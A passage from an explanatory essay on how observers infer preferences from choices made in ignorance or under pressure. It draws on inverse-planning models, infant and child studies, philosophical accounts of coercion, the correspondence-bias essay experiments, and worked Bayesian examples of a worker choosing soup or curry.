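The second row matters most for choices made in ignorance. An observer who assumes that the student knows everything can't explain his beliefs at all, and is noticeably worse at working out what he likes. Participants did not make this assumption. When the student went straight to the Korean truck without checking the far spot, they did not count a Lebanese truck parked there as an option he had turned down, and its presence made no difference to their ratings.

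Some of the fit is less impressive than it looks. The model based on movement cues predicted belief ratings as well as the full model did, although it needed ten fitted weights and its predictions fell mostly into two clusters. Desire ratings varied mainly between seven broad types of scenario. Once the researchers controlled for type, the full model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no correlation with those ratings. Both papers describe 78 scenarios, five of them with no rational interpretation, and ratings from 16 people, so the 2017 figures are probably a reanalysis of the same data rather than a replication.

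In the 2017 paper's second experiment, participants learned which of three food carts the student preferred, watched him search, and had to say where the carts stood, which only he could see. Over 19 paths, the full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the model in which he knows everything. People can evidently use behaviour to infer someone's desires when they know what is on offer, or to infer what is on offer when they know the desires.

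Both experiments found this pattern in people's answers, but they did not establish how people arrive at those answers. Baker and colleagues say that an observer could infer the student's desires from his whole path, then use those desires to infer what he must have expected at the start, without weighing every combination of belief and desire at once.

In both papers, ratings of belief fitted less well than ratings of desire. The 2011 paper suggests this is because a hand moving towards a glass shows that the person wants a drink, but no movement shows so directly what she thinks is in the glass.

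Researchers have since built similar models of moral judgment, emotion and conversation. But Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* that each model covers a particular agent in a particular task. They propose describing the general ability as a programming language, with built-in terms such as "knows" and "wants", that a modeller could use to write a model for any situation. The modeller would still have to add the hatch and the swapped labels to the canteen program by hand.

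### The closed Noodle Shop

The food-truck experiments may have prompted participants to think about beliefs by asking about them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, instead had people explain behaviour in their own words. They wanted to improve software that learns preferences from behaviour. Such software usually treats departures from the best choice as random noise, so it can mistake a systematic error for a preference.

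Their model of the chooser also uses the softmax rule and expected utility under the chooser's own beliefs. It adds a weakness for immediate rewards, and the chooser may or may not foresee this weakness. Given a path through a small map of restaurants, the program calculates a joint probability for the chooser's utilities, beliefs, susceptibility to temptation and randomness.

In one example, a man takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café. The shorter route would have taken him past a donut shop, so he may have been avoiding temptation, or he may just be erratic. But his route also goes past the Noodle Shop, which is closed. Given a firm belief that it was open, the route is most probable if he likes noodles a lot. If he did not believe it was open, the route is no evidence about whether he likes noodles, because it is equally probable either way. As with the swapped labels, the observer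 can't work out what the man likes without also working out what he believed.

Forty people wrote explanations of this route, and 31 wrote about another in which the man passed one donut shop and ended up at a second, farther one. People in both groups mentioned false beliefs without being prompted. Some thought he had been heading for noodles and settled for the café when he found the noodle shop closed, and others thought he had not known about the nearer donut shop. For both routes, the three leading types of explanation were the same for the model and the participants, with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation.

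In a separate experiment, 120 people knew that the man had accurate information, and they rated temptation highest as an explanation. This suggests people look for a different cause once they can rule out ignorance. But these participants had also seen him go to the vegetarian café twice before, and they rated ready-made explanations instead of writing their own. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of knowing what he believed.

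Evans and colleagues also showed 50 people a man who ate at a donut shop twice and at the vegetarian café once. Of these people, 54% inferred that he preferred the café, and the model gave this a probability of 0.59. The result is good evidence that people don't simply count choices, but weaker evidence that most people infer a preference for the café, since the paper's margin of error of 7 points includes an even split. The 54% is a share of participants, whereas the 0.59 is a degree of confidence, so if every participant had been 59% sure, all of them would have answered "café".

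### Infants, puppets and unfamiliar fruit

Even infants may be sensitive to what a chooser can see. In the standard experiment, infants watch someone reach repeatedly for one of two objects, and then the experimenter swaps the objects' positions. Infants look longer when they notice a significant change, and they look longer if the person now reaches for the other object than if she reaches for the same object in its new place. Woo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* that researchers take this as evidence that six-month-olds see a reach as aimed at an object rather than a place.

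The second object is essential to inferring a preference. In 2005 Luo and Baillargeon showed infants of five and a half months a self-propelled box that kept approaching the only object in view. When a second object appeared, the infants did not look longer if the box approached that one instead. *Recognizing the role of perception in action at 6 months* (Luo and Johnson, 2009) kept both objects in the scene and varied what the person reaching could see. Six-month-olds treated her repeated reaches as a preference only if she could detect both objects. They treated an object hidden from her like an absent one, and an observer should treat the hatch that the worker doesn't know about the same way.

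A rival explanation is that the infants never saw the action as having a goal. Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, showed 32 infants an animated block that repeatedly approached a single object by a curved path. Half the infants saw a wall that made the detour necessary, and the other half saw no wall. A second object then appeared. Twelve of the 16 infants who had seen the wall looked longer when the block went to the new object, compared with 7 of the 16 who had not.

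The first group apparently expected the block to stick to its old goal, although the block had never had a choice. So when infants in the earlier experiments formed no expectation, they may have been unsure whether the agent had a goal, rather than which object it preferred. These studies are good evidence that infants take account of what an agent can see, but not that they reason about preferences as adults do. Researchers have also failed to replicate some related findings, in which infants or toddlers seemed to look ahead to where someone would act, though those experiments measured anticipation rather than surprise.

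Children begin to reason explicitly about false beliefs between the ages of four and five, on tests that researchers now adapt for language models. Jara-Ettinger, Lydic and colleagues, in *Beliefs about desires*, studied whether children of that age also understand that people can be ignorant of their own tastes. Two puppets each had to choose between a rambutan and an African cucumber, and both chose the rambutan. One puppet knew what both fruits tasted like, and the other had never seen them before. Both knew what was on offer, so they differed only in how well they could predict what they would enjoy.

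The children heard that one puppet had said "Yum!" and the other "Yuck!", and all 16 thought that the knowledgeable one had said "Yum!". In a second experiment, 15 of 16 thought that the inexperienced puppet was the one who changed its mind after a bite. Children could also infer which puppet was inexperienced from how it reacted, though less reliably. When told which puppet had disliked the fruit, 12 of 16 identified it as the inexperienced one, and a replication produced the same score. When told which puppet had changed its mind, 13 of 16 identified it as the inexperienced one.

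These results look better than those of Pesowski, Denison and Friedman, who found that five- and six-year-olds had trouble seeing why it mattered that a girl didn't know about the better toy. But the rambutan task showed children an informed and an uninformed chooser together and asked which was which, so a child with only a slight leaning toward the right answer could get it right. Children might need a firmer understanding to avoid drawing a conclusion about a single chooser. Similarly, Amemiya and colleagues found that children notice constraints more easily when they have seen someone choose freely.

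A chooser who knows about both options may still switch between them because she likes one only slightly more. In *Preschoolers' Understanding of Graded Preferences*, Hu, Lucas and colleagues (2015) had a duck puppet choose object A over object C five times out of five, and object B over C seven times out of ten. The duck chose B more often in total, but 25 of 31 preschoolers said that it liked A more. They took its occasional choices of C as a sign that it liked B only somewhat better than C. The duck looked at both objects before every choice, so ignorance was an unlikely explanation. If the worker takes soup on Monday and curry on Tuesday, she may like them about equally or she may have only just discovered the hatch. To tell which, an observer needs to know when she discovered it.

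### Preferences over labels and over outcomes

An uninformed choice arguably still shows a preference, given what the chooser believed. The worker wanted the pot marked "curry", and she took it. Nobody has full information when choosing a lunch, a house or a career, so if a false belief disqualified a choice as evidence of preference, little evidence would remain.

This is correct but incomplete, because inverse planning still uses such choices as evidence. With the swapped labels, her choice favours a curry preference by 9 to 1. The mistake is to infer a preference over outcomes from a preference over labels without checking that the two match. She preferred the pot marked "curry" to the pot marked "soup" because she expected to eat curry. Someone who records the label will conclude that she likes curry, which is probably true, while someone who records what was on her tray will conclude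 that she likes soup. Outcomes are normally a better guide to what people want, but here the label is better because she relied on it when choosing. The same problem arises when people rate an AI system after seeing only part of what it did, since they may be endorsing what they thought it did.

The objection has less force when she doesn't know about the hatch. She chose soup over nothing, or over salad, and her choice could not have expressed an attitude to the curry. When she is merely unsure what an option is, her choice shows a preference between gambles. A curry lover may leave a covered pot alone because it might hold tripe. If the observer treats the pot simply as curry, her caution will look like a dislike of curry.

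The hardest case is a choice made without having tried the alternative. Suppose a worker knows exactly where the curry is, has never tasted it, and takes soup because she expects to dislike curry. She does rank soup above curry, so it seems correct to infer that she prefers soup. Yet she might love curry if she tried it. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues argue that the choices of someone who has never tasted the food reveal only her best guess, and that we may learn nothing from them about her lasting preferences. Jara-Ettinger, Floyd and colleagues (2017) argue more generally, in *Children understand that agents maximize expected utilities*, that people can be uncertain or wrong about what they want, and that observers have to allow for this when deciding whether an action reveals a preference.

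That claim seems too strong if "preference" means her present ranking, which her choice does reveal. It is correct if "preference" means what she would enjoy. To predict what she will choose tomorrow, an observer needs her present ranking and some idea of how likely she is to try the curry. A friend planning to cook for her needs to know what she would enjoy, and her choice of soup is poor evidence of that until she has tasted both.

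## Choices made under pressure

A worker who knows what is on the counter and has tried all of it may still take soup because her boss has forbidden the curry. Her choice then depends on how much she minds an argument with her boss as well as on which dish she prefers.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Philosophers still discuss coercion largely in terms that Robert Nozick set out in a 1969 article. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* distinguishes physical coercion from coercion by threat. A boss who dragged the worker away from the curry would remove it from her choice set, while a boss who threatens her leaves it there but attaches a penalty to choosing it.

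A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she doesn't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she does. Nozick held that only threats coerce. Telling the two apart requires a baseline situation to compare the proposal with. Suppose a boss tells a worker that she can leave at four on Friday if she chooses soup. This is an offer if everyone normally works until six, but a threat if everyone normally leaves at four.

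A proposal can be an offer compared with what normally happens but a threat compared with what morality requires. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is better than the usual morning, but the owner should not be beating anyone. Nozick's answer was to compare the proposal with whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat. That preference is obvious, but in harder cases an observer would have to know one of a person's preferences before deciding whether she had acted under threat.

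The normal course of events can also be a misleading baseline. According to the lecture handout *Coercion* (2026), Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but is only making them a poorer offer.

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 theory defines coercion in moral terms. A proposal is coercive only if it is wrongful and the victim is morally entitled to give in to it. An employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" is therefore coercing the employee, while one who says "do your job or I will fire you" is not. Opponents reply that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing the suspect, even though the threat is legitimate.

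Who is right about the police officer makes little difference to inferring preferences. If the suspect drops the gun, that is no better evidence that he wanted to be unarmed than if a robber had given the order. Legitimacy matters only indirectly, for example if people are more willing to defy a demand they think wrongful. Wertheimer's definition still helps to explain when pressure invalidates consent or excuses a wrong. *Notes to Coercion* reports that he thought several baselines were useful, depending on what is at issue.

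### What handing over a wallet shows

A robber says "your money or your life", and the victim hands over her wallet. She made a choice, because she could have refused and faced the consequences, even though we would naturally say that she had no choice.

In ordinary speech, someone can make a choice without having had one. Shepard and O'Grady (2016), in *What kinds of alternative possibilities are required of the folk concept(s)*, asked 60 people about characters such as Stephanie, who agrees to go on a camping trip without knowing that the organisers have cancelled it. Participants were as willing to say that she "made a choice" as when the trip was still on, but less willing to say that she "had a choice". Her agreement is good evidence that she wanted to go, whether or not the trip was on, so it would be a mistake to discount it because she "had no choice".

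The robbery victim's options are to give up the wallet and live, or to keep it and die. Let u_life be the value she puts on staying alive, u_money the value she puts on keeping the money, and u_give what she gains from giving money to a stranger, which is negative if she hates doing so. With two options, the softmax rule becomes

$$P(\text{hands it over}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(u_{\text{life}} + u_{\text{give}} - u_{\text{money}})\big)}$$

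Suppose she values her life 20 units more than the money. She then hands over the wallet with a probability above 99.999%, whether she gains 2 units from giving or loses 2. The likelihood ratio between a generous victim and a miserly one is therefore almost exactly 1. Her choice is strong evidence that she prefers her life to her money, but practically no evidence that she likes giving money away. If the robber would take the wallet from her body anyway, she loses the money under both options. The money then cancels out of the comparison, as soup did on the menu of tomato and lentil soups, and her choice shows only that she wants to live.

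Coercion differs from unavailability, but it also removes an option. Before a robber threatens her, the victim can keep her wallet and live. The threat takes that option away and leaves her to choose between two worse ones. An offer adds an option and leaves the old ones in place. Someone who accepts an offer therefore shows that she prefers the deal to carrying on as before, while someone who gives in to a threat does not. The useful baseline for this comparison is what she could have had if nobody had made the proposal.

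### Orders, rewards, expectations and advice

Much everyday pressure involves no explicit threat. A boss's order may carry an unspoken threat, or the worker may obey because she thinks the boss is entitled to give the order. A reward for taking soup makes soup more attractive relative to curry, just as a penalty for taking curry does. But people often mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain, so a fine may influence them more than a bonus of the same size.

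Social expectation is harder to separate from preference. Kiener mentions people deciding whether to give a kidney to a relative. A woman may see no morally acceptable alternative to donating one to her husband, or she may fear what the family would say. In both cases, her donation shows that she prefers donating to refusing, all things considered. If she would have donated even if nobody could find out, her own sense of duty moved her, and most people would count doing her duty among the things she wants. If she would not have, the donation is mainly evidence that she cares what the family thinks.

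Deference means going along with someone else's judgment. The worker may take the soup a colleague recommends because she feels pressure to be polite, or because the recommendation makes her think the colleague knows something about the curry. In an example from *I Switch Therefore I Like*, parents recommend broccoli to two children. Alex accepts it and Finn insists on chocolate. Finn probably likes chocolate much more than broccoli, but Alex may also prefer chocolate and have gone along with the parents. Earlier experiments found that adults reason this way, inferring a stronger preference when someone rejects a default than when someone accepts it.

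### When pressure and preference point the same way

People under pressure sometimes do what they wanted to do anyway. *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition* (Woolfolk, Doris and Darley, 2005) describes an office where the boss presses everyone to give to charity. Dan is committed to giving and donates happily, while Julie donates only to appease the boss. Someone who sees only the list of donors can't tell them apart. Evidence that Dan wanted to give has to come from elsewhere, such as his cheerfulness or what he gave before the boss asked.

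If pressure completely explains Dan's donation, the observer's opinion of him should stay the same, so the observer should not conclude that he gave unwillingly, either. But the order itself may be evidence of a preference. A boss has little reason to forbid curry to a worker who never eats it, so an observer who hears of the ban might reasonably think the worker more likely to prefer curry.

Frankfurt imagined a more extreme case, in which a man acts on his own initiative, unaware that someone is waiting to make him do it if he wavers. An observer who knows that nobody intervened can take the act as good evidence of what the man wanted, even though he would have done it either way. In the international survey *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, 82% of participants judged that a wrongdoer in such a scenario acted freely, so people can evidently call an act free without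 thinking that the person had an alternative. Asian respondents ascribed less freedom than those in Europe, the Middle East and the Americas.

### Threats that fail and offers that cannot

Kiener also describes a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity. Many theorists would say that she was not coerced, because she was not trying to avoid harm. Others define coercion by what the coercer does. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most work since Nozick has focused instead on how the victim's situation changes.

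To infer the victim's preferences from her choice, an observer needs to know only what she believed. If she was sure the gun was fake, the threat does not explain why she handed over the money, and her choice is good evidence of pity or generosity. An observer who discounted the choice because he saw a gun would miss this evidence. If she mistook a toy gun for a real one, her choice is as uninformative as it would be if the gun were loaded. When the observer is unsure what she believed, he has to infer her belief together with her preferences, as with the swapped labels in the canteen.

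Accepting an offer can show as little about what someone wants as giving in to a threat. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a millionaire who will pay for a poor woman's child to have life-saving treatment, but only if she sleeps with him. Feinberg thought this offer coercive because refusing it has an unacceptable consequence. David Zimmerman held that an offer coerces only if the person making it is also keeping the recipient from something better, like an employer who offers poorly paid work while preventing the applicant from finding any elsewhere. On either view, the mother's acceptance shows that she prefers her child's survival to refusing the millionaire. It is little evidence that she desires him, because a woman who loathed him would probably accept too.

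Pressure can also affect choices after its source is gone. Suppose the boss who forbade curry leaves after a year, and the worker keeps taking soup. She may falsely believe that the ban still stands. She may know it has ended but still feel uneasy about taking curry. Kiener notes a similar worry about prisoners, who may come to feel that they can't refuse anything their guards ask. Or she may take soup out of habit, without comparing the dishes. The softmax rule then describes her badly, and another soup lunch adds much less evidence than a fresh decision would. She may also have come to like soup after a year of eating it. Watching her take more soup won't distinguish these possibilities, but it might help to tell her that the ban is over, or to move the soup so that she has to stop and think.

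### Blaming people for what they wanted

Experiments on coerced actors mostly measure how responsible or free people judge the actor to be. Woolfolk and colleagues gave students stories about Bill, who discovers that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. Hijackers then seize their plane and order Bill to shoot Frank, which he does in every version. In some versions, Bill has already decided to kill Frank and is glad of the opportunity, which the researchers call identifying with the act. In others, he has forgiven Frank and is horrified.

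The researchers also varied the pressure. Under moderate constraint, Bill faced three nervous hijackers and had some chance of resisting. Under high constraint, he faced eight, who threatened to kill him, Frank and ten others if he refused. In a third version, a "compliance drug" moved Bill's hand. The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale. The freedom ratings come from a separate group who read nothing about whether Bill wanted to obey.

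| | Moderate constraint | High constraint | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility if Bill wanted to kill Frank | 5.49 | 4.81 | 3.25 |
| Responsibility if he did not | 4.38 | 3.11 | 2.25 |
| Freedom to do otherwise | 5.21 | 3.08 | 1.98 |

When Bill shot Frank with no hijackers involved, people rated his freedom at 6.63 on average and his responsibility at 6.44. So pressure reduced both ratings, but at every level of pressure people held Bill more responsible if he had wanted Frank dead. The experiment with the drug had only 48 students across six versions of the story, so its averages are rough.

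Woolfolk and colleagues say that this result violates the discounting principle, the rule that observers infer less about an actor when the situation explains the act. It may violate a version of the rule that concerns responsibility. But it is not evidence that people fail to discount when they infer preferences, because readers were told what Bill wanted and did not have to infer it from the shooting. A reader could consistently blame Bill for welcoming the order and accept that the shot alone would have revealed little about his wishes, since eight armed men gave the order.

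### Who counts as forced

Moral judgments also affect whether people think someone was forced to act. Phillips and Knobe, in *Moral Judgments and Intuitions about Freedom*, told 52 people in a shopping mall about a captain who can save his ship in a storm only by throwing something heavy overboard. Agreement that he "was forced" to do this averaged 4.6 out of 7 when he threw his wife's cargo overboard and 1.9 when he threw his wife overboard.

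Phillips and Knobe found the same pattern with orders. In their example, a chief of surgery orders a doctor to prescribe a drug. In one version, the doctor dislikes the patient and knows the drug will cure her. In the other, he likes her and knows it will kill her. He prescribes it in both versions. People agreed more that the rules forced him when the patient recovered (4.9) than when she died (2.9). In a further study with 60 people, agreement that he "did not really have the option" of refusing averaged 5.5 when she recovered and 2.9 when she died. They conclude that people first judge the act morally, and that this judgment affects which alternatives seem open to the actor.

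A less surprising explanation for at least part of the difference is that most captains would presumably throw out cargo in a storm, but few would throw out their wives. Compliance is uninformative only when nearly everyone would comply, so drowning his wife does reveal something about the captain. Phillips and Knobe also describe an earlier experiment by Reeder and Spores in which a man either gives to a charity box or steals from it because his date asks him to. People did not think him especially good for giving, but they did think him immoral for stealing. The same explanation applies, since plenty of people would give a little money to please a date but few would steal from a charity.

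To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to ask how many people would have done the same, though the explanations may overlap. *It's not what you did, it's what you could have done*, by Bernhard, LeBaron and Phillips, describes a proposal that a wrongful act makes the alternatives seem more normal by comparison and therefore more available. Under either explanation, asking whether someone "was forced" is a poor substitute for asking what she wanted, since both stories included the doctor's wishes and he acted against them in both.

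### Motives under a death threat

Monroe, Reeder and James (2015), in *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action*, came closer to measuring inferred wants. They told 56 students about a rich businessman who had given nothing to charity for years and then gave $10 million to a school system serving poor children. In one version, he decided to do so on his own. In the other, intruders had tied him up and said they would kill him unless he paid.

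Students rated how far he had intentionally "helped the children", "given money to a charitable cause" and "done a good deed". The average was 5.68 out of 7 when he acted freely and 2.44 when he was threatened. The average for concrete steps, such as writing the cheque, fell less, from 6.18 to 4.76. The students also rated his motives, and when he was threatened, they saw him as trying to stay alive much more than trying to help. These ratings match the prediction from the wallet example. He meant to write the cheque, but writing it was not evidence that he wanted to give.

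The researchers combined the ratings by subtracting those for one kind of motive from those for the other. A low combined score could mean that students thought the man less charitable, or only that they thought him more frightened. A careful observer would become more certain that he was afraid without thinking him any less charitable than before he paid. The ratings also cover only why he acted on that occasion, not whether he generally likes to help children. Because the experiment used a death threat, it can't show how people judge choices made under milder pressure, which psychologists have studied mainly with essays whose writers were assigned a side.

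### Children and the freedom to do otherwise

Kushnir, Wellman and Chernyak, in *Preschoolers' Understanding of Freedom of Choice*, define belief in freedom of choice as the belief that someone who did one thing could have done another. *A Comparison of American and Nepalese Children's Concepts of Freedom of Choice* examined this belief in children aged 4 to 11. According to Medical Xpress (2013), researchers read nine short stories to 45 Nepalese and 31 American children. Children of all ages in both countries said that people can choose to follow their preferences but can't choose to do the impossible. Young children in both countries also thought that social obligations limit what people can do. By about age 10, American children were less inclined than Nepalese children to see obligations as limits.

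In five studies, *What Counts as a Choice?* found that adults in American settings were more likely than adults in Indian settings to see actions as choices. Indians were more likely to see an action as a choice when it was a response to someone else than when it was not. Two observers from different cultures might therefore agree about why a worker obeyed her boss but disagree about whether she made a choice.

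None of this shows what children or adults would infer about her taste in food. Children may say that she had to obey and still think that she likes soup. Many of the children Amemiya and colleagues tested similarly thought that a girl preferred the only toy she could get.

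## How far a pressured choice should be discounted

The worker ate soup after her boss forbade curry. How much an observer should discount that choice as evidence that she prefers soup depends on how many curry lovers would have obeyed. Social psychologists have argued since the 1960s about whether ordinary observers discount pressured choices enough, relying mostly on experiments in which people read an essay and guess what its writer really thought.

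### The Castro essays

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer to an exam question. For some students, the question required the writer either to defend Castro's Cuba or to criticise it, and the essay followed that instruction. For others, the writer could choose a side. The students then rated how far the writer would really agree with ten statements about Cuba, for a total score from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). A second experiment used the opening speech for a college debate, and the team's adviser either assigned a side or let the debater choose.

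| | Pro-Castro text | Anti-Castro text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, writer chose | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam, side assigned | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Debate, writer chose | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| Debate, side assigned | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

In both experiments, the gap between the two assigned writers' scores was half as large as the gap between writers who had chosen freely. The assigned writers should have received the same score if assigned essays carried no evidence. A third experiment used taped speeches about racial segregation, and the speaker had a list of ready-made arguments to draw on. The gap for assigned speeches was 57% of the gap for chosen ones if the speaker came from New Jersey, and 49% if he came from Georgia.

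In the debate experiment, readers of an assigned pro-Castro speech understood that the writer had little choice, rating the writer's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some readers first had to write a speech on an assigned side themselves, and this made no systematic difference to their ratings.

Jones and Harris had expected the writer's freedom to matter mainly when he said something surprising. The debate experiment supported this, since a chosen anti-Castro speech and an assigned one produced almost the same score. Most American students opposed Castro, so readers probably expected an anti-Castro writer anyway. The averages also don't show how much readers disagreed about the assigned pro-Castro exam essay. Its scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with 3 or 4 for the other essays, so some readers evidently took it as the writer's real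 opinion while others gave it almost no weight.

Jones and Harris concluded, with some hesitation, that readers gave the essays more weight than a rational analysis would. They also noted that an assigned essay might be informative, because the writer could have refused, he still had to find and arrange the arguments, and a fluent defence of Castro might suggest some sympathy. They thought the effect would disappear if someone under very strong pressure read out a speech he had been handed.

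### Why psychologists called it an error

The case for calling it an error rests on the psychologist Harold Kelley's discounting principle, under which an observer should give one cause less weight when another plausible cause is present. Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, illustrate it with a wet lawn. Someone who has just bought automatic sprinklers sees wet grass and concludes that they worked overnight. Then she reads that it rained. Rain wets a lawn with or without sprinklers, so she should now be no more confident that the sprinklers worked than she was before she looked outside. Kelley called this pattern "multiple sufficient causes". The more general name is explaining away, and researchers have since tested people and language models on it.

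A sold-out curry is like the rain, because it fully explains why the worker took soup. Many psychologists treated the exam question the same way. If the instructions explained the essay, the writer's attitude was not needed to explain it, and readers who inferred an attitude were making a mistake. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) defines the bias as inferring someone's lasting dispositions from behaviour that the situation can entirely explain. Lee Ross had argued in 1977 that the bias comes from a general tendency to underestimate the power of situations, which he named the fundamental attribution error. On his account, this tendency is also why Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments surprise people so much. They do not expect a man in a lab coat to get ordinary people to give a stranger electric shocks.

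Gilbert and Malone thought that observers discount pressured behaviour too little for four reasons, one of which is underestimating how strongly situations affect people. Observers may also not notice the pressure at all. Knowing about the pressure may distort how they see the behaviour, so that a hostage's mildly anti-American statement sounds extreme. Or they may jump to a conclusion about the person and fail to correct it.

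The evidence for failed correction comes from a 1988 experiment by Gilbert, Pelham and Krull. People watched a silent video of a nervous-looking woman talking to a stranger, with subtitles giving the topics. These were either embarrassing, such as her sexual fantasies, or dull, such as her hobbies. Viewers with nothing else to do judged her a less anxious person when the topics were embarrassing, since almost anyone might look nervous discussing them. Viewers who also had to memorise the topics judged her equally anxious in both cases, so they had the information but didn't use it.

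Gilbert and Malone also warn against treating pressure like unavailability, because pressure affects people only through how they see the situation. But some people refuse under pressure, while no one can choose an unavailable option, and this difference counts against the charge of error.

### How many would have complied

Michael Morris and Richard Larrick worked out in 1995 when complete discounting is correct. According to *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”* (Walker, Smith and Vul, 2022), Morris and Larrick's main result is that an observer should infer nothing about a second cause only if the first is sufficient. For the essays, the instruction is sufficient only if everyone who received it would have followed it.

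Bayes' rule gives the reason. Suppose that every supporter of Castro would write the pro-Castro essay when told to, and that a share q of his opponents would. The likelihood ratio in favour of the writer being a supporter is 1/q. If all the opponents would comply, the ratio is 1 and the essay is no evidence of the writer's view. If 85% would, the ratio is about 1.2, and a reader who started at even odds should put the probability that the writer supports Castro at 0.54. If 67% would, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability is 0.6.

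Morris and Larrick repeated the Castro experiment and also asked readers for their own probabilities, such as how likely an opponent of Castro was to write in his favour if instructed. Readers expected about 85% compliance on average, and their inferences about the writer were consistent with these estimates. When Steven Sherman instructed students in 1980 to write in support of a controversial policy at their own university, about 67% did. Readers were therefore right that not everyone follows such instructions. If compliance with the Castro assignment was close to Sherman's figure, they even slightly overestimated the instructions' effect, though students may be more resistant when the policy affects them than when the exercise is about Cuba.

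According to Khemlani and Oppenheimer, Morris and Larrick's analysis considers not only sufficiency but also how common each cause is, how many causes there are, and whether they occur independently. If a debate adviser assigns each side to students who already believe in it, the assignment and the belief are not independent. An assigned essay is then good evidence of its writer's opinion, even if nobody ever refuses an assignment.

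These arguments show that readers should infer something from an assigned essay. It is harder to say whether they should infer half as much as from a freely chosen one. The rise from 0.5 to 0.54 is small, but it is a change in the probability that the writer supports Castro, while the readers in 1967 rated how strongly the writer supported him. Comparing the two requires a model in which attitudes come in degrees.

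### Adding situation and disposition

Walker and colleagues provide one. Let a be the probability that a person performs some act. Situation strength, s, is how much the circumstances raise or lower the log odds of the act, and disposition, d, is how much the person's own inclinations do. The model simply adds them:

$$\log\frac{a}{1-a} = s + d$$

Their example is a museum visitor who may put money in a donation jar. With no pressure, the situation strength s is 0, and a visitor whose d is 1 donates 73% of the time. If a watchful attendant raises this to 92%, s is about 1.5. An observer who sees a donation knows s and has to infer d. As in the lunch example, the observer starts from a prior, here a bell curve over how generous visitors are, and applies Bayes' rule.

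Suppose the average visitor has a d of 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Walker and colleagues report that after a free donation, the observer should estimate the visitor's generosity at 0.39 on average. If she donates although the jar is missing, which they treat as pressure against donating (s = −3), the estimate is 0.75. If she donates after the attendant guilt-trips her (s = 3), it is only 0.08. Their equations give about 0.41, 0.86 and 0.06, so the reported figures are best read as rough values, but the order is the same. The last figure is above zero because a few very stingy visitors would have refused despite the guilt trip, and this visitor is probably not one of them.

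For the Castro essays, the model's assumptions are that attitudes have a standard deviation of 2.5 and that instructions have a strength of 2, enough to make 88% of neutral students comply. These numbers were not fitted to the data. With them, the model produces the same pattern as the human readers, with a large gap between freely chosen essays and a smaller one between assigned essays. The match is only qualitative, because nobody in 1967 recorded how strong readers thought the instructions were, and nobody knows exactly how readers turned their opinions into scores. Still, the gap for assigned essays stays well above zero under a wide range of assumptions, and it nearly vanishes only when more than about 98% of neutral people would comply.

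The size of the gap is much more sensitive to the compliance rate. With the assumed numbers, the equations give a gap for assigned essays about 61% as large as the gap for chosen ones, after conversion to a bounded scale like the original. Real readers' gap was about 50% as large, so by this standard they discounted slightly too much. But the assumed 88% compliance among neutral students implies that only about 74% of all students comply, and barely half of those who oppose Castro. If the instructions were strong enough for 85% of all students to comply, as Morris and Larrick's readers expected, the gap should shrink to about 40%, and real readers discounted slightly too little. Nobody measured the compliance rate at the time, so the 1967 results can support either conclusion.

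A stronger reason to take the model seriously is that it explains results that a simple bias toward attributing behaviour to disposition does not. In 1982 George Quattrone reversed the essay experiment by telling readers the writer's opinion and asking how much pressure the experimenters had put on him. Readers inferred pressure in the direction of the essay even when the writer already held the view he expressed. If people always overrated dispositions, these readers should have thought that his opinion explained the essay. In the model, s and d play identical roles, so knowing one never completely rules out the other.

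Half-hearted compliance can count as evidence of the opposite attitude. Some of the debate speeches in the 1967 study argued both sides. Readers rated the writer's support for Castro at 33 on average if the adviser had told him to support Castro, and at about 40 if the adviser had told him to oppose Castro. In a 1971 experiment on legalising marijuana, readers thought that a student who wrote a weak essay for his assigned side probably disagreed with it. A neutral student given the same instructions would have written a stronger one, so his own attitude must have weakened the essay. Likewise, if a worker's boss tells her to have soup and she takes the smallest bowl in the canteen, that may be evidence that she wanted the curry.

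### The boss's order worked through

The two types of worker in the lunch example fit the same equation. On an ordinary day, the log odds of taking soup are 2.2 for someone who prefers soup and −2.2 for someone who prefers curry. Suppose the boss's order gets 80% of curry lovers to take soup. That corresponds to log odds of about 1.4, so the order has a situation strength of about 3.6. Adding 3.6 to a soup lover's 2.2 gives 5.8, which means that 99.7% of soup lovers take soup. Starting from even odds, the probability that a worker who takes soup prefers it is

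$$\frac{0.997 \times 0.5}{0.997 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 0.555$$

If she had chosen soup freely, the probability that she prefers it would be 0.9. Measured in log odds, choosing soup under the order provides a tenth as much evidence as choosing it freely, and this comparison can also be the basis for a score. Ten soup lunches under the order provide as much evidence as one freely chosen soup lunch, if she decides afresh each day.

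If she takes the curry, the boss's order makes her choice more informative. 20% of curry lovers defy the boss, compared with 0.3% of soup lovers, so the ratio is about 65 to 1 and the probability that she prefers curry is about 0.985. The table gives both results for orders of different strengths.

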